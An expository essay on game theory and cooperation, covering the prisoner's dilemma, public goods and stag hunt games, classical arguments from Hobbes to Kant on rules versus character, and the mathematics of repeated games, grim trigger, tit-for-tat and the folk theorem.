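# Incentives and Good Character in Sustained Cooperation

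## The prisoner's dilemma, incentives and good character

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose. Much of it concerns cooperation, which here means making a sacrifice that benefits other people. Neighbours, firms and states often cooperate for years, although each could gain by leaving the sacrifice to others. There are two broad explanations. Cooperating may be in their interest, because they will meet again, have a reputation to lose, face a penalty or have signed a contract. Or they may be disposed to cooperate, and do so even when it leaves them worse off.

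Long before game theory, Thomas Hobbes explained most human cooperation by rational self-interest, and Joseph Butler tried to refute him in the 1720s. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) sides with Hobbes and regards the current dispute among experimental economists as a continuation of the earlier one. Both sides now argue over one small game, the prisoner's dilemma.

### The payoff table

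The prisoner's dilemma is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who researched military strategy at the Rand Corporation. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

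The dilemma also arises without crime. In the encyclopedia's other example, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's colour, and each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap, so the swap they both want does not happen. Any trade in which one side could take the goods and keep the money has this form.

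Suppose now that Rose and Bill play for dollars. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting means declining to pay the cost.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | Rose 3, Bill 3 | Rose 0, Bill 5 |
| **Rose defects** | Rose 5, Bill 0 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

The four amounts have traditional names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. Any two-player game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. These numbers are common in the field; according to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the organisers of computer competitions in 2004 and 2005 used them. They also satisfy 2R > T + S, a condition that matters once people play more than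 one round. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.50 a round, less than the 3 each gets from steady cooperation.

If Bill cooperates, Rose gets $3 by cooperating and $5 by defecting. If Bill defects, she gets $0 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. She does better by defecting in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what Bill will do. Game theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning that it is better against every move the other player could make. Bill's payoffs are symmetric to Rose's, so the same is true for him. Each of them can reason this way without knowing the other's payoffs or whether the other is rational.

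An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 5 instead of 3. Neither is an outcome in which only one player cooperates, because that player could defect and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, and the game's only one, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both players from 1 to 3. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *social dilemma* is the general case, with any number of players, in which each gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none does.

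Many readers feel that something has gone wrong here, and that Rose should ask what would happen if everybody reasoned as she does. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, attributes this idea to Spinoza, Kant and his own mother, and rejects it. It would be bad if everyone defected, but Rose decides only for herself, and her choice does not change Bill's.

A more careful version of the objection is that if Bill thinks very much as Rose does, her choice is good evidence about his. Suppose that, whichever move she makes, the chance that he makes the same one is *p*. Her expected payoff is then 3*p* from cooperating and 5(1 − *p*) + *p* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The standard reply is that Rose's move is evidence of Bill's but does not cause it, so she gains by defecting whatever he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,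 philosophers remain divided over this. The usual analysis follows the causal reply, and among strangers who have no special reason to expect matching choices, defecting is better on both approaches.

### Four players and a common pool

Larger groups face the same problem when they pay for something that everyone can use, such as clean air or a flood wall. Economists study it with the *public goods game*. In the design of Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same moment how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A player's income is therefore

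(20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of the group).

A player who contributes one token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The other three receive 0.4 each, 1.2 between them, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. Any return per token that is below 1 for the individual and above 1 for the group creates this conflict, and here the two figures are 0.4 and 1.6. The extreme cases give a table that looks much like Rose and Bill's:

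| Your income | The other three keep everything | The other three contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute all 20** | 8 | 32 |
| **You keep all 20** | 20 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens brings a player 12 more in either column, so it is the dominant choice. If all four players reason this way, each ends with 20 instead of 32. CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version with the same numbers, has students work out the left-hand column themselves before they play.

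Some group problems are less regular than the public goods game. In an election, one more vote changes the result only when the others fall exactly one short, so staying at home is better in nearly every case but is not a dominant strategy. On an overgrazed pasture, the temptation to graze more grows as others graze less, because a less grazed field is worth more to the herdsman who uses it. The public goods game is easier to interpret in the laboratory because it leaves out these complications. A purely selfish player who understands the rules contributes nothing, whatever they expect others to do.

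### The stag hunt

Expectations matter a great deal in the stag hunt, a game related to the prisoner's dilemma. It comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them could catch a passing hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a share of the deer a value of 4, a hare 3, and a failed deer hunt 0.

| | Bill hunts stag | Bill hunts hare |
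|---|---|---|
| **Rose hunts stag** | Rose 4, Bill 4 | Rose 0, Bill 3 |
| **Rose hunts hare** | Rose 3, Bill 0 | Rose 3, Bill 3 |

If Rose is sure that Bill will hunt stag, she wants to do so too, because 4 is more than 3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium here, and so is hunting hare separately. But even moderate doubt about Bill's reliability might stop her. Hunting stag has the higher expected value only if she thinks the chance that he will turn up is above three quarters, so if she thinks it is only half, she should hunt hare.

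This problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose the hunt needs four people and Rose thinks each of the other three is 90 per cent likely to come, independently of one another. The chance that all three come is about 73 per cent, so she should stay with the hare. Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, trust does not help. If Rose is certain that Bill will cooperate, she has her strongest reason to defect, because defecting will give her a payoff of 5. Skyrms (2007) shows how close the two games are by changing the payoffs one step at a time. He starts with a case where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. He then makes cooperating counterproductive when the partner defects, which yields a stag hunt. Finally, he makes defecting against a cooperator the better choice,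 which yields a prisoner's dilemma.

### Two ways to change the choice

Skyrms's steps can also run backwards, and either explanation of cooperation can supply the push.

*Structure* is any feature of the situation, outside the agent's motives, that makes the consequences of its choice depend on whether it cooperates. Suppose a court takes three dollars from anyone who defects against a cooperator. The temptation falls from 5 to 2, below the reward of 3, and Rose and Bill now face a stag hunt, in which each wants to cooperate if the other will. If the court instead fines every defection three dollars, whatever the other player did, defecting brings 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating still brings 3 and 0. Cooperation then dominates, and Rose no longer needs to trust Bill. A one-dollar fine would be too small, because defecting against a cooperator would still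 bring 4. Repetition can have a similar effect without a court, by making how others treat an agent later depend on what it does now.

*Virtue*, or good character, is a standing motive or disposition to cooperate even at a net loss to the agent. It changes how much the agent values the dollar payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves. Imagine that no court exists, but Rose dislikes cheating someone who has dealt fairly with her as much as she dislikes losing $3. She could still get $5 by cheating, but that outcome is worth only $2 to her. She therefore cooperates with a cooperator and receives $3, which is $2 less than she could have had.

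Rose now ranks the outcomes as she would under the court's penalty, and she behaves the same way. But if the court closes, she will still cooperate, while people who cooperated only because of the penalty will defect. If someone without her scruples takes her place, the penalty will still deter defection, but her scruples no longer will.

The word "overall" in the definition needs care. A shopkeeper who gives a refund today to keep a customer for ten years loses money now, but not overall. If we counted every act that involves an immediate sacrifice as virtue, we would mistake much ordinary prudence for virtue.

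### Dollars and what people care about

Rose's case raises a problem about the numbers themselves. If she values the 5 at 2, which figure belongs in the table?

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, separates material payoffs from preferences. He calls the rules and their material consequences, usually money, a *game protocol*. It becomes a game only when one adds the players' preferences over everything that might happen. In his example, a simple bargaining experiment, one person proposes to split a sum either evenly or 90 to 10. The other may refuse the uneven split, in which case both get nothing. Early experimenters assumed that people care only about their own money, so they predicted that proposers would offer the uneven split and responders would accept it. In the laboratory, many proposers offered a sizable share and many responders turned small ones down, which researchers at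 first took as evidence against game theory. But if the responder would rather have nothing than accept a tenth, and the proposer knows it, the theory predicts an even split. The experiments had refuted the assumption that people care only about their own money. Weibull adds that preferences may even depend on how an outcome came about, as when someone refuses a gift of stolen money.

Economists call the numbers that represent such preferences *utilities*, which are meant to cover everything the player cares about, including money, fairness, guilt and other people's welfare. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, describes the underlying preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". So somebody who knowingly cooperates in what looks like a one-round prisoner's dilemma was not in one, at least in terms of utilities. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference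 Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts this conclusion but disputes Binmore's argument for it. Binmore defines utilities by choices, so the analyst gives defection a higher number because the player would choose it. Lehtinen objects that players never get to choose among all four outcomes, so their moves cannot determine all the utilities. Hausman makes a similar point: Rose, like every player of the game, would rather the other player, Bill, cooperated, but no choice open to her could reveal this preference.

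If Rose is altruistic enough to count Bill's dollars exactly as she counts her own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her, either lopsided outcome 5, and mutual defection 2. She cooperates whatever he does and faces no dilemma. *Beyond Indifferent Players* demonstrates that in some games even a little altruism or enmity can turn a dilemma in observable payoffs into a different game in utilities. But altruists can face a prisoner's dilemma too, as Tilley points out in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*. Two aid workers who want nothing for themselves but are devoted to different villages could each find it best to hold back supplies that both villages need pooled.

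Whether good character sustains cooperation is therefore a substantive question only when payoffs are material. In a table of utilities, the answer is trivially no, because the numbers already include whatever virtue could contribute. From here on, "payoff" means money, points or some other material result unless the word "utility" appears.

Even complete knowledge of someone's utilities would not settle what that person does, because people make mistakes. So do large language models, which increasingly act on people's behalf. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes preferences from mistakes in a public goods game and two related dilemmas. The researchers prompt a model with a persona meant to give it certain preferences over outcomes, then describe its behaviour with a utility function and mechanisms that let its decisions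 depart from the best choice. A model that contributes little may place a low value on the group's income, or it may value that income but choose badly.

### Tit-for-tat

The strategy *tit-for-tat* is hard to classify as either structure or virtue. In a game of many rounds, a player using it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between computer programs that people had submitted. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the second tournament's original code, and tit-for-tat won again, although the mix of programs suited it especially well. Successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive.

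Axelrod (2000) holds that the prospect of future rounds supports such reciprocity "even among egoists", though it sounds like the behaviour of a decent person. Hume explains why in a passage that Skyrms quotes, where he says that he learns to do another man a service "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees a service in return. A selfish Rose who expects many more rounds with a Bill who plays tit-for-tat may copy his moves for the sake of the income. A fair-minded Rose may copy them because she thinks people should get the treatment they give. Both make the same moves round after round, so a long record of cooperation is no evidence about which of them is playing. A round that both players know to be the last would tell them apart. If Bill has just cooperated, tit-for-tat requires Rose to cooperate again and get 3, but the selfish Rose defects to get 5 because no more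 rounds follow.

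## The argument that structure rather than character sustains cooperation

People who draw up rules, like anyone watching Rose play tit-for-tat, can see what someone does but not why. Since the seventeenth century, many political thinkers have concluded that rules should work whatever people's motives are. Their argument has five steps, though none of them set it out quite this way.

1. In a social dilemma, cooperating costs the cooperator something.
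2. People differ in character, and a group cannot count on all its members being good.
3. Cooperators without protection do not last. Others exploit them, or they lose heart, or selection (any process, such as imitation or competition, that makes better-paid strategies more common) replaces them with defectors.
4. Changing the consequences can make cooperating the best choice even for a selfish person.
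5. Therefore, cooperation that lasts rests on structure.

### Why good people need protection

Premise 1 is part of the definition of a social dilemma. Rose loses $1 or $2 by cooperating, but she gains $3 from Bill's cooperation if she cooperates too and $4 if she doesn't. Each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this feature led the philosopher David Gauthier to give the game a central place in his moral theory. It also means that Rose would gladly accept a rule that bound her, provided it also bound Bill.

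Premise 2 doesn't require most people to be bad. In *De Cive*, Hobbes argues that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, the righteous would have to guard against everyone because they could not tell who was who. In *Leviathan* (1651), he asks doubtful readers to consider their own habits. They arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even inside the house, although they know there are laws and officers to enforce them. He allows that some people keep their word out of pride in not needing to break it, but in the chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* he calls this a generosity "too rarely found to be presumed on".

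Premise 3 involves three separate mechanisms. The simplest is exploitation. Hobbes warns that whoever carries out their side of a bargain first, with no power to compel the other side, hands themselves over to an enemy. Discouragement works more slowly. The political scientist Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, describes conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do but differ in how much free riding they will tolerate. The least tolerant cut their contributions first, which disappoints the next least tolerant, and eventually only the most determined still give much. This can happen even in a group where most members started out willing.

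Selection would reduce the share of cooperators even if none of them ever stopped cooperating. Suppose that 90 per cent of a large population always cooperate, the rest always defect, and people meet at random. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, cooperators average 2.70 a round and defectors 4.60. If each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff, cooperators make up 84 per cent of the next generation and less than half of the population after four generations.

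The biologist Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the best-known argument of this kind. A herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole profit but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth and whether appeals to conscience could restrain it. Parents who ignored such appeals would have more children than those who heeded them, and if children take after their parents, through genes or upbringing, each generation would have less conscience than the one before. Hardin believed the same holds for any appeal to people to limit their use of a commons.

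That extension is much weaker than the original argument. Parents who limit their families have fewer children by definition, but a herdsman who limits his herd doesn't necessarily have fewer children or fewer imitators. And if conscience spreads by teaching, a childless schoolteacher can pass it on to hundreds of pupils.

Hardin also had a short-term objection to appeals to conscience, which does not depend on heredity. People may suspect that whoever makes the appeal will privately think them simpletons for standing aside while everyone else helps themselves. He preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. He argued that taxpayers grumble but accept compulsion because voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience. He drew the same conclusion about population, and wanted societies to give up the freedom to decide how many children to have.

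### Why selfish people can cooperate

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says the punishment for breaking an agreement must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking it. Rose gains at most $2 by defecting, so the court's $3 fine is enough to deter her if she is certain to be caught. If the court catches only half of all defectors, the fine has to exceed $4.

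In the same chapter Hobbes considers an opponent he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. Hobbes asks whether it is against the Foole's interest to keep his word when the other party has already performed, or when some power would make that party perform. He sets aside promises made where neither side has any security. He replies first that a reckless act is unreasonable even if it turns out well, because the person who did it could not have counted on the luck. Second, nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. If the Foole breaks his word and shows that he thinks this reasonable, a group will admit or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes for his survival.

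This argument relies on reputation, so it is only as strong as the chance of discovery. If cheating gains $2 and expulsion would cost $40, cheating pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. Hobbes can answer that the Foole would die if expelled, but few agreements have such high stakes. Hobbes also distinguishes prudence from good character. He considers someone who avoids injustice only out of fear unrighteous, because advantage rather than justice governs that person's will.

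Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorses a maxim, which he credits to earlier political writers, that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. He adds that it is strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explains this partly by arguing that people are more honest in private life than in a party, where they can be sure of their own side's approval whatever their opponents think of them. He also argues that because assemblies decide by majority, once self-interest sways more than half the members, the whole body acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

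The maxim is therefore a rule of design, not a description of people. An engineer may build a bridge to carry a line of fully loaded lorries without expecting one to cross it. Hume's test case also relies on some honesty. He thought the House of Commons was strong enough to take over the rest of the British constitution, and that it didn't because the crown had many offices to hand out, which gave individual members a private reason to hold back. But he also says the crown gets its way with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

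In *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defence of the proposed United States Constitution, Madison addresses the problem that judges and ministers may be knaves too. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he writes, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since neither is true, a government has to be able to control both the governed and itself. Madison proposes giving the officials in each branch the legal means and the personal motives to resist the other branches, so that one person's ambition checks another's. Rival interests then make up for "the defect of better motives", so the government does not need an incorruptible guardian at the top.

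Madison did not think this was enough. He called the government's dependence on the people the primary control and the checks between branches auxiliary. Four months later, he told Virginia's ratifying convention that it was "a chimerical idea" to expect any form of government to secure liberty or happiness without any virtue in the people. They needed enough virtue and intelligence to elect good representatives.

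In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace between states, Kant argues that organising a state is a soluble problem "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". He was replying to contemporaries who thought a republic would need a nation of angels. Each devil wants laws because its survival depends on them, but is secretly inclined to exempt itself. The constitution has to set these private intentions against one another so that everyone behaves in public as if they had none. A person can then be a good citizen without being morally good. Kant doesn't describe such a constitution. He holds that the problem must have a solution because it requires only knowledge of how selfish inclinations work, and he points out that existing states, though badly organised, already come close to lawful conduct towards one another.

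### Necessary, sufficient or a better investment

People who accept the five steps often slide between three conclusions, which need different evidence.

One claim is that structure is *necessary*, meaning that cooperation in a social dilemma does not last without it. Hobbes and Hardin both hold this, and premises 1 to 3 support it. A group that cooperated for a long time would count against it if defecting paid, nobody could identify the defectors, and cooperators got nothing in return. Generosity in a single round is not enough. Ostrom reports that people in one-round public goods experiments typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their money, which is hard to reconcile with universal selfishness. But contributions fall when the game is repeated, and more than 70 per cent of people give nothing in a round they know is the last.

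Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, describes a case that is harder to reconcile with the necessity claim. She cites Mara Loveman's research on people who founded human rights organisations under Latin American military dictatorships. The state had made cooperation far more dangerous than staying at home, since joining could get a person killed. A defender of the claim might reply that the members rewarded one another with loyalty, protection or esteem. Perhaps they did, but anyone who looks hard enough can find some social reward behind almost any good deed. To make the necessity claim testable, its defenders have to say in advance which consequences count as structure, and then check whether they were present.

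Kant's devils illustrate the stronger conclusion that structure is *sufficient*, meaning that under the right rules, cooperation lasts whatever people's characters, as long as they understand their own interests. Premise 4 does not establish this. A fine can make cooperation the best choice for Rose, but it doesn't follow that anyone will set up the court, or that a selfish judge will fine a friend. Sufficiency would be in doubt if two communities had the same rules, resources and formal powers of enforcement, but only one cooperated, because its members had better motives. It would also be in doubt if a system of rules stopped working once its judges and inspectors began to put their own interests first.

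The remaining, comparative conclusion is that effort spent on improving structure yields more cooperation than the same effort spent on improving character. Hardin seems to believe this too, but the premises contain nothing about costs or the size of effects. Someone could think structure and character are both indispensable and still prefer to spend additional money on courts.

Whether better rules would do more for cooperation than better character probably depends on the institutions a place already has. Suppose 80 of 100 traders are honest regardless. Where there is no court, a new one might deter 15 of the other 20 from cheating, which is more than moral teaching is likely to achieve. Where good courts already exist, most of the remaining cheating may be of a kind that no court can detect, and another judge would achieve little. The claim that structure matters more would be wrong for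 a given place if equal spending on moral education, or on choosing more trustworthy people, raised cooperation more than better rules did. It would also be wrong if new penalties reduced cooperation by eroding goodwill as much as they increased it through deterrence.

### The case for character

Critics of the argument object to treating rules as though nobody had to write, interpret and enforce them. Few of them think that people can do without rules.

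The first objection is that rules are incomplete. A hospital can dock a night nurse's pay for missing a round, but no contract specifies how carefully she should listen to a frightened patient, and no inspector could measure it. Nobody can penalize conduct they can neither describe nor observe. This objection limits premise 4, because changing the consequences cannot secure some of the most valuable cooperation.

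Enforcers also need a reason to enforce. Ostrom points out that agreeing on a rule takes time and effort, and that everyone benefits from the rule whether or not they helped to make it. The same is true of monitoring and punishment. If selfish people cannot solve the original dilemma, they should not be able to solve these further dilemmas either. This is another objection to premise 4, which assumes that somebody will change the consequences.

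The political scientist Beryl Crowe makes a similar case about modern states in a 1969 reply to Hardin. Crowe argues that coercion works only while most people share the values behind it, and that active resistance by about a tenth of the population can defeat a state unwilling to resort to genocide. Crowe also describes how public outcry leads to a new regulatory agency, the public relaxes, and organised interests keep up the pressure until the agency serves the businesses it was meant to control and recruits its staff from them. Madison's method of setting officials' ambitions against each other is a good defence against an official who grabs power, but less obviously so against officials who all profit from ignoring abuses. Hardin conceded that administrators are prone to corruption and called for "corrective feedbacks" to keep them honest, but did not work out what these would be.

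Aristotle disagrees with premise 2, or at least with treating character as a fixed fact that designers must work around. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that people become just by doing just acts, and that lawgivers make citizens good by forming their habits. Kant also expected good constitutions to improve morals, but as a consequence of a system that could work without that improvement. Aristotle considers it the purpose of legislation, and thinks lawgivers who don't achieve it have failed. If he is right, some of the cooperation that we credit to good laws comes from the characters those laws have formed.

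Ostrom also challenges premise 3. If people know one another's types and can choose their partners, conditional cooperators consistently earn more than egoists. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, two cooperators who find each other get 3 each per round, while the defectors they avoid get only 1 each from playing one another. If nobody has information about types, egoists do better. Choosing partners is itself a form of structure, because it makes Rose's income depend on whether she cooperates, but it helps cooperators only if there are others to find. Ostrom therefore accepts that good motives need institutions to back them up, and her field studies of long-lived commons found members monitoring and punishing one another at their own expense. But she rejects the idea that institutions could sustain cooperation without good motives.

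The economist Samuel Bowles doubts that the effects of structure and character can be added together, because an incentive may weaken the motive it is meant to supplement. This objection bears on premise 4 and on the comparative conclusion. If he is right, a fine large enough to restrain the selfish could still reduce cooperation overall by changing how everyone else sees the choice to cooperate.

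## When repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

People who expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements, because each can punish the other by refusing to cooperate later. John Nash, for whom the Nash equilibrium is named, saw this early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sent written comments on a draft report of the first experiment, the hundred-round game of 1950, in which he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that could always go on. He also described a strategy, now known as grim trigger, that is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

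Suppose that after every round Rose and Bill play again with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. They reach the second round with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so a payoff of *x* in every round has an expected total of

*x* + δ*x* + δ²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − δ).

The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is 0.5 and 10 when δ is 0.9. The same formula applies when the game is certain to continue but the players value a dollar in the next round at only δ dollars now.

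### Grim trigger

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on always defects. If Bill uses it and Rose always cooperates, she expects R/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets T once. Bill will never cooperate again, so she can do no better afterwards than defect too, which brings P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good for her when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

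Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, Rose expects $6 either way. At 0.9, she expects $30 from cooperating and $14 from defecting. At 0.25, she expects $4 from cooperating and $5.33 from defecting. She can't do better by collecting $3 for a while and defecting later, because the chance of another round never changes, so the comparison in round twenty is the same as in round one.

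Rose might wonder whether Bill would really carry out his threat. An ordinary equilibrium doesn't settle this, because it requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy, and if the threat works, Bill never has to carry it out. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* also requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see. Grim trigger meets this requirement. After a defection, both players defect for ever, and a player who cooperated instead would get $0 rather than $1 in that round without changing anything that follows.

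*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the same condition and notes that no punishment in this game is harsher than grim trigger. If grim trigger cannot deter defection, no other punishment can, and steady mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The paper also points out that some cooperation may still be possible below the threshold, because players can take turns. Suppose Rose and Bill alternate between $5 and $0, and each defects for ever if the other misses a turn. The player whose turn it is to cooperate can expect 5δ/(1 − δ²) from cooperating and 1/(1 − δ) from refusing, so cooperating is at least as good once δ reaches 0.25.

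### Tit-for-tat

If Bill plays tit-for-tat instead, he remembers only Rose's last move. Whenever she cooperates, the game returns to where it began, so if defecting pays once, it pays again each time she gets back to that point. This leaves only two plans that could beat steady cooperation. Rose can defect for ever, which gives T + δP/(1 − δ) and so the same condition as before. Or she can defect and cooperate by turns, which brings her T, S, T, S and so on. Over each pair of rounds, steady cooperation is at least as good as alternation when R + δR ≥ T + δS. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains cooperation if δ is at least the larger of

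(T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

If Bill plays tit for tat, Rose gains nothing by defecting for ever once δ reaches 1/2, and nothing by alternating between defection and cooperation once δ reaches 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. When δ is 0.6, she expects $7.50 from steady cooperation, $6.50 from defecting for ever and $7.81 from alternating. Alternating would not work against grim trigger, because Bill would never cooperate again after her first defection.

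Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that players may not want to carry out its punishment. Suppose that Bill has just defected against a cooperating Rose, and both now follow the strategy. They take turns defecting for ever, and her payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If she let his defection pass and cooperated once, she would get 3 in every round. By the same comparison as before, she does at least as well by punishing him only if δ is at most 2/3. But the threat deters Bill only if δ is at least 2/3. So if δ is above 2/3, the threat works, but Rose would do better not to carry it out.

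Game Theory 101's online lecture *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* finds only one discount factor at which the strategy is subgame perfect. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, no discount factor works. After a round of mutual defection, two tit-for-tat players defect forever, although either could break out by cooperating once and then collecting $5 in every second round. At δ = 2/3, breaking out is worth $6 and staying put is worth $3. A selfish Rose therefore wants Bill to believe that she will retaliate but would rather not do so when the time comes, whereas someone who retaliates out of indignation is willing to follow through.

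### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two strategies among infinitely many. Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repetition makes a wide range of outcomes possible. They called this result the *folk theorem* because nobody had published it. The theorem depends on two definitions.

A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if Rose and Bill can produce it by mixing the four outcomes in their table in some proportion. The feasible set V contains every weighted average of (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1).

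A pair is *individually rational* if each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. Write gᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ) for player i's payoff when i chooses aᵢ and the other player chooses aⱼ. The amount that i can always secure is

mᵢ = min over aⱼ of [max over aᵢ of gᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ)].

The worst that Bill can do to Rose is defect, and her best reply then brings her 1, so m is 1 for both of them. The pairs that are feasible and individually rational form the set

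V* = {(v₁, v₂) in V : v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂}.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that, in two-player games, for every (v₁, v₂) in V* there is a δ₀ < 1 such that for all δ between δ₀ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with average payoffs v₁ and v₂. The average payoff is (1 − δ) times the discounted total. The exact result assumes that players can coordinate on a public random event, such as a coin toss they both see. Without one, they can still get as close to (v₁, v₂) as they like.

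James Friedman had proved an earlier version in 1971. His proof covers outcomes that give every player more than some equilibrium of the one-round game, and players punish a deviation by returning to that equilibrium forever. This is enough for the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is both the equilibrium and the worst that players can inflict on each other. In other games, the harshest punishment may hurt the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 in every round while holding a cheater to 0. Earlier proofs threatened punishers who shirked with a longer punishment, and threatened those who failed to enforce it with an even longer one. That method can fail when players discount the future, because very distant payoffs hardly count. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds, and restart the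 count if either one shirks.

With three or more players, this method can fail, and the players who punish a cheat may need to be rewarded afterwards. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff, so any reward for the punishers also rewards the cheat. In that game, some individually rational outcomes are not subgame perfect equilibria, however patient the players are.

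Many of the outcomes in V* are unattractive. With repetition, the threat that sustains fair dealing can also sustain exploitation. Suppose Rose always cooperates while Bill cooperates only every second round, and both will defect for ever if either departs from this pattern. In the long run Rose averages $1.50 a round and Bill $4. When δ is 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because Rose would get only $1 a round once the pattern broke down.

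Always defecting is an equilibrium too, whatever the value of δ. If Bill will defect no matter what Rose does, cooperating costs her $1 in that round and brings her nothing later. Repetition therefore works more like the court that fined only people who defected against a cooperator than like the one that fined every defection. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where the changed consequences make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because Rose still has to trust Bill.

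Economists have often filled this gap by assuming that players will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them jointly. Dal Bó and Fréchette criticise this assumption. In the laboratory games they survey, people frequently defect even where cooperation is an equilibrium.

### How confident Rose has to be

Suppose Rose is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks Bill is choosing between the same two. Her expected totals when δ is 0.6 are as follows.

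| Rose's expected total, δ = 0.6 | Bill plays grim trigger | Bill always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose plays grim trigger** | 7.50 | 1.50 |
| **Rose always defects** | 6.50 | 2.50 |

If Bill plays grim trigger, Rose gains $1 by doing the same. If he always defects, she loses $1 by cooperating in the first round. She should therefore cooperate only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to cooperate. For games like this, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined a strategy as *risk-dominant* if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy.

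For any δ, cooperating with a grim-trigger player gains Rose R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ), and cooperating with a defector costs her P − S. Grim trigger is risk-dominant when the gain is at least as large as the cost, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With Rose and Bill's payoffs, this is 3/5, or 0.6. The minimum belief that justifies cooperating is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. This minimum falls quickly as the relationship gets longer.

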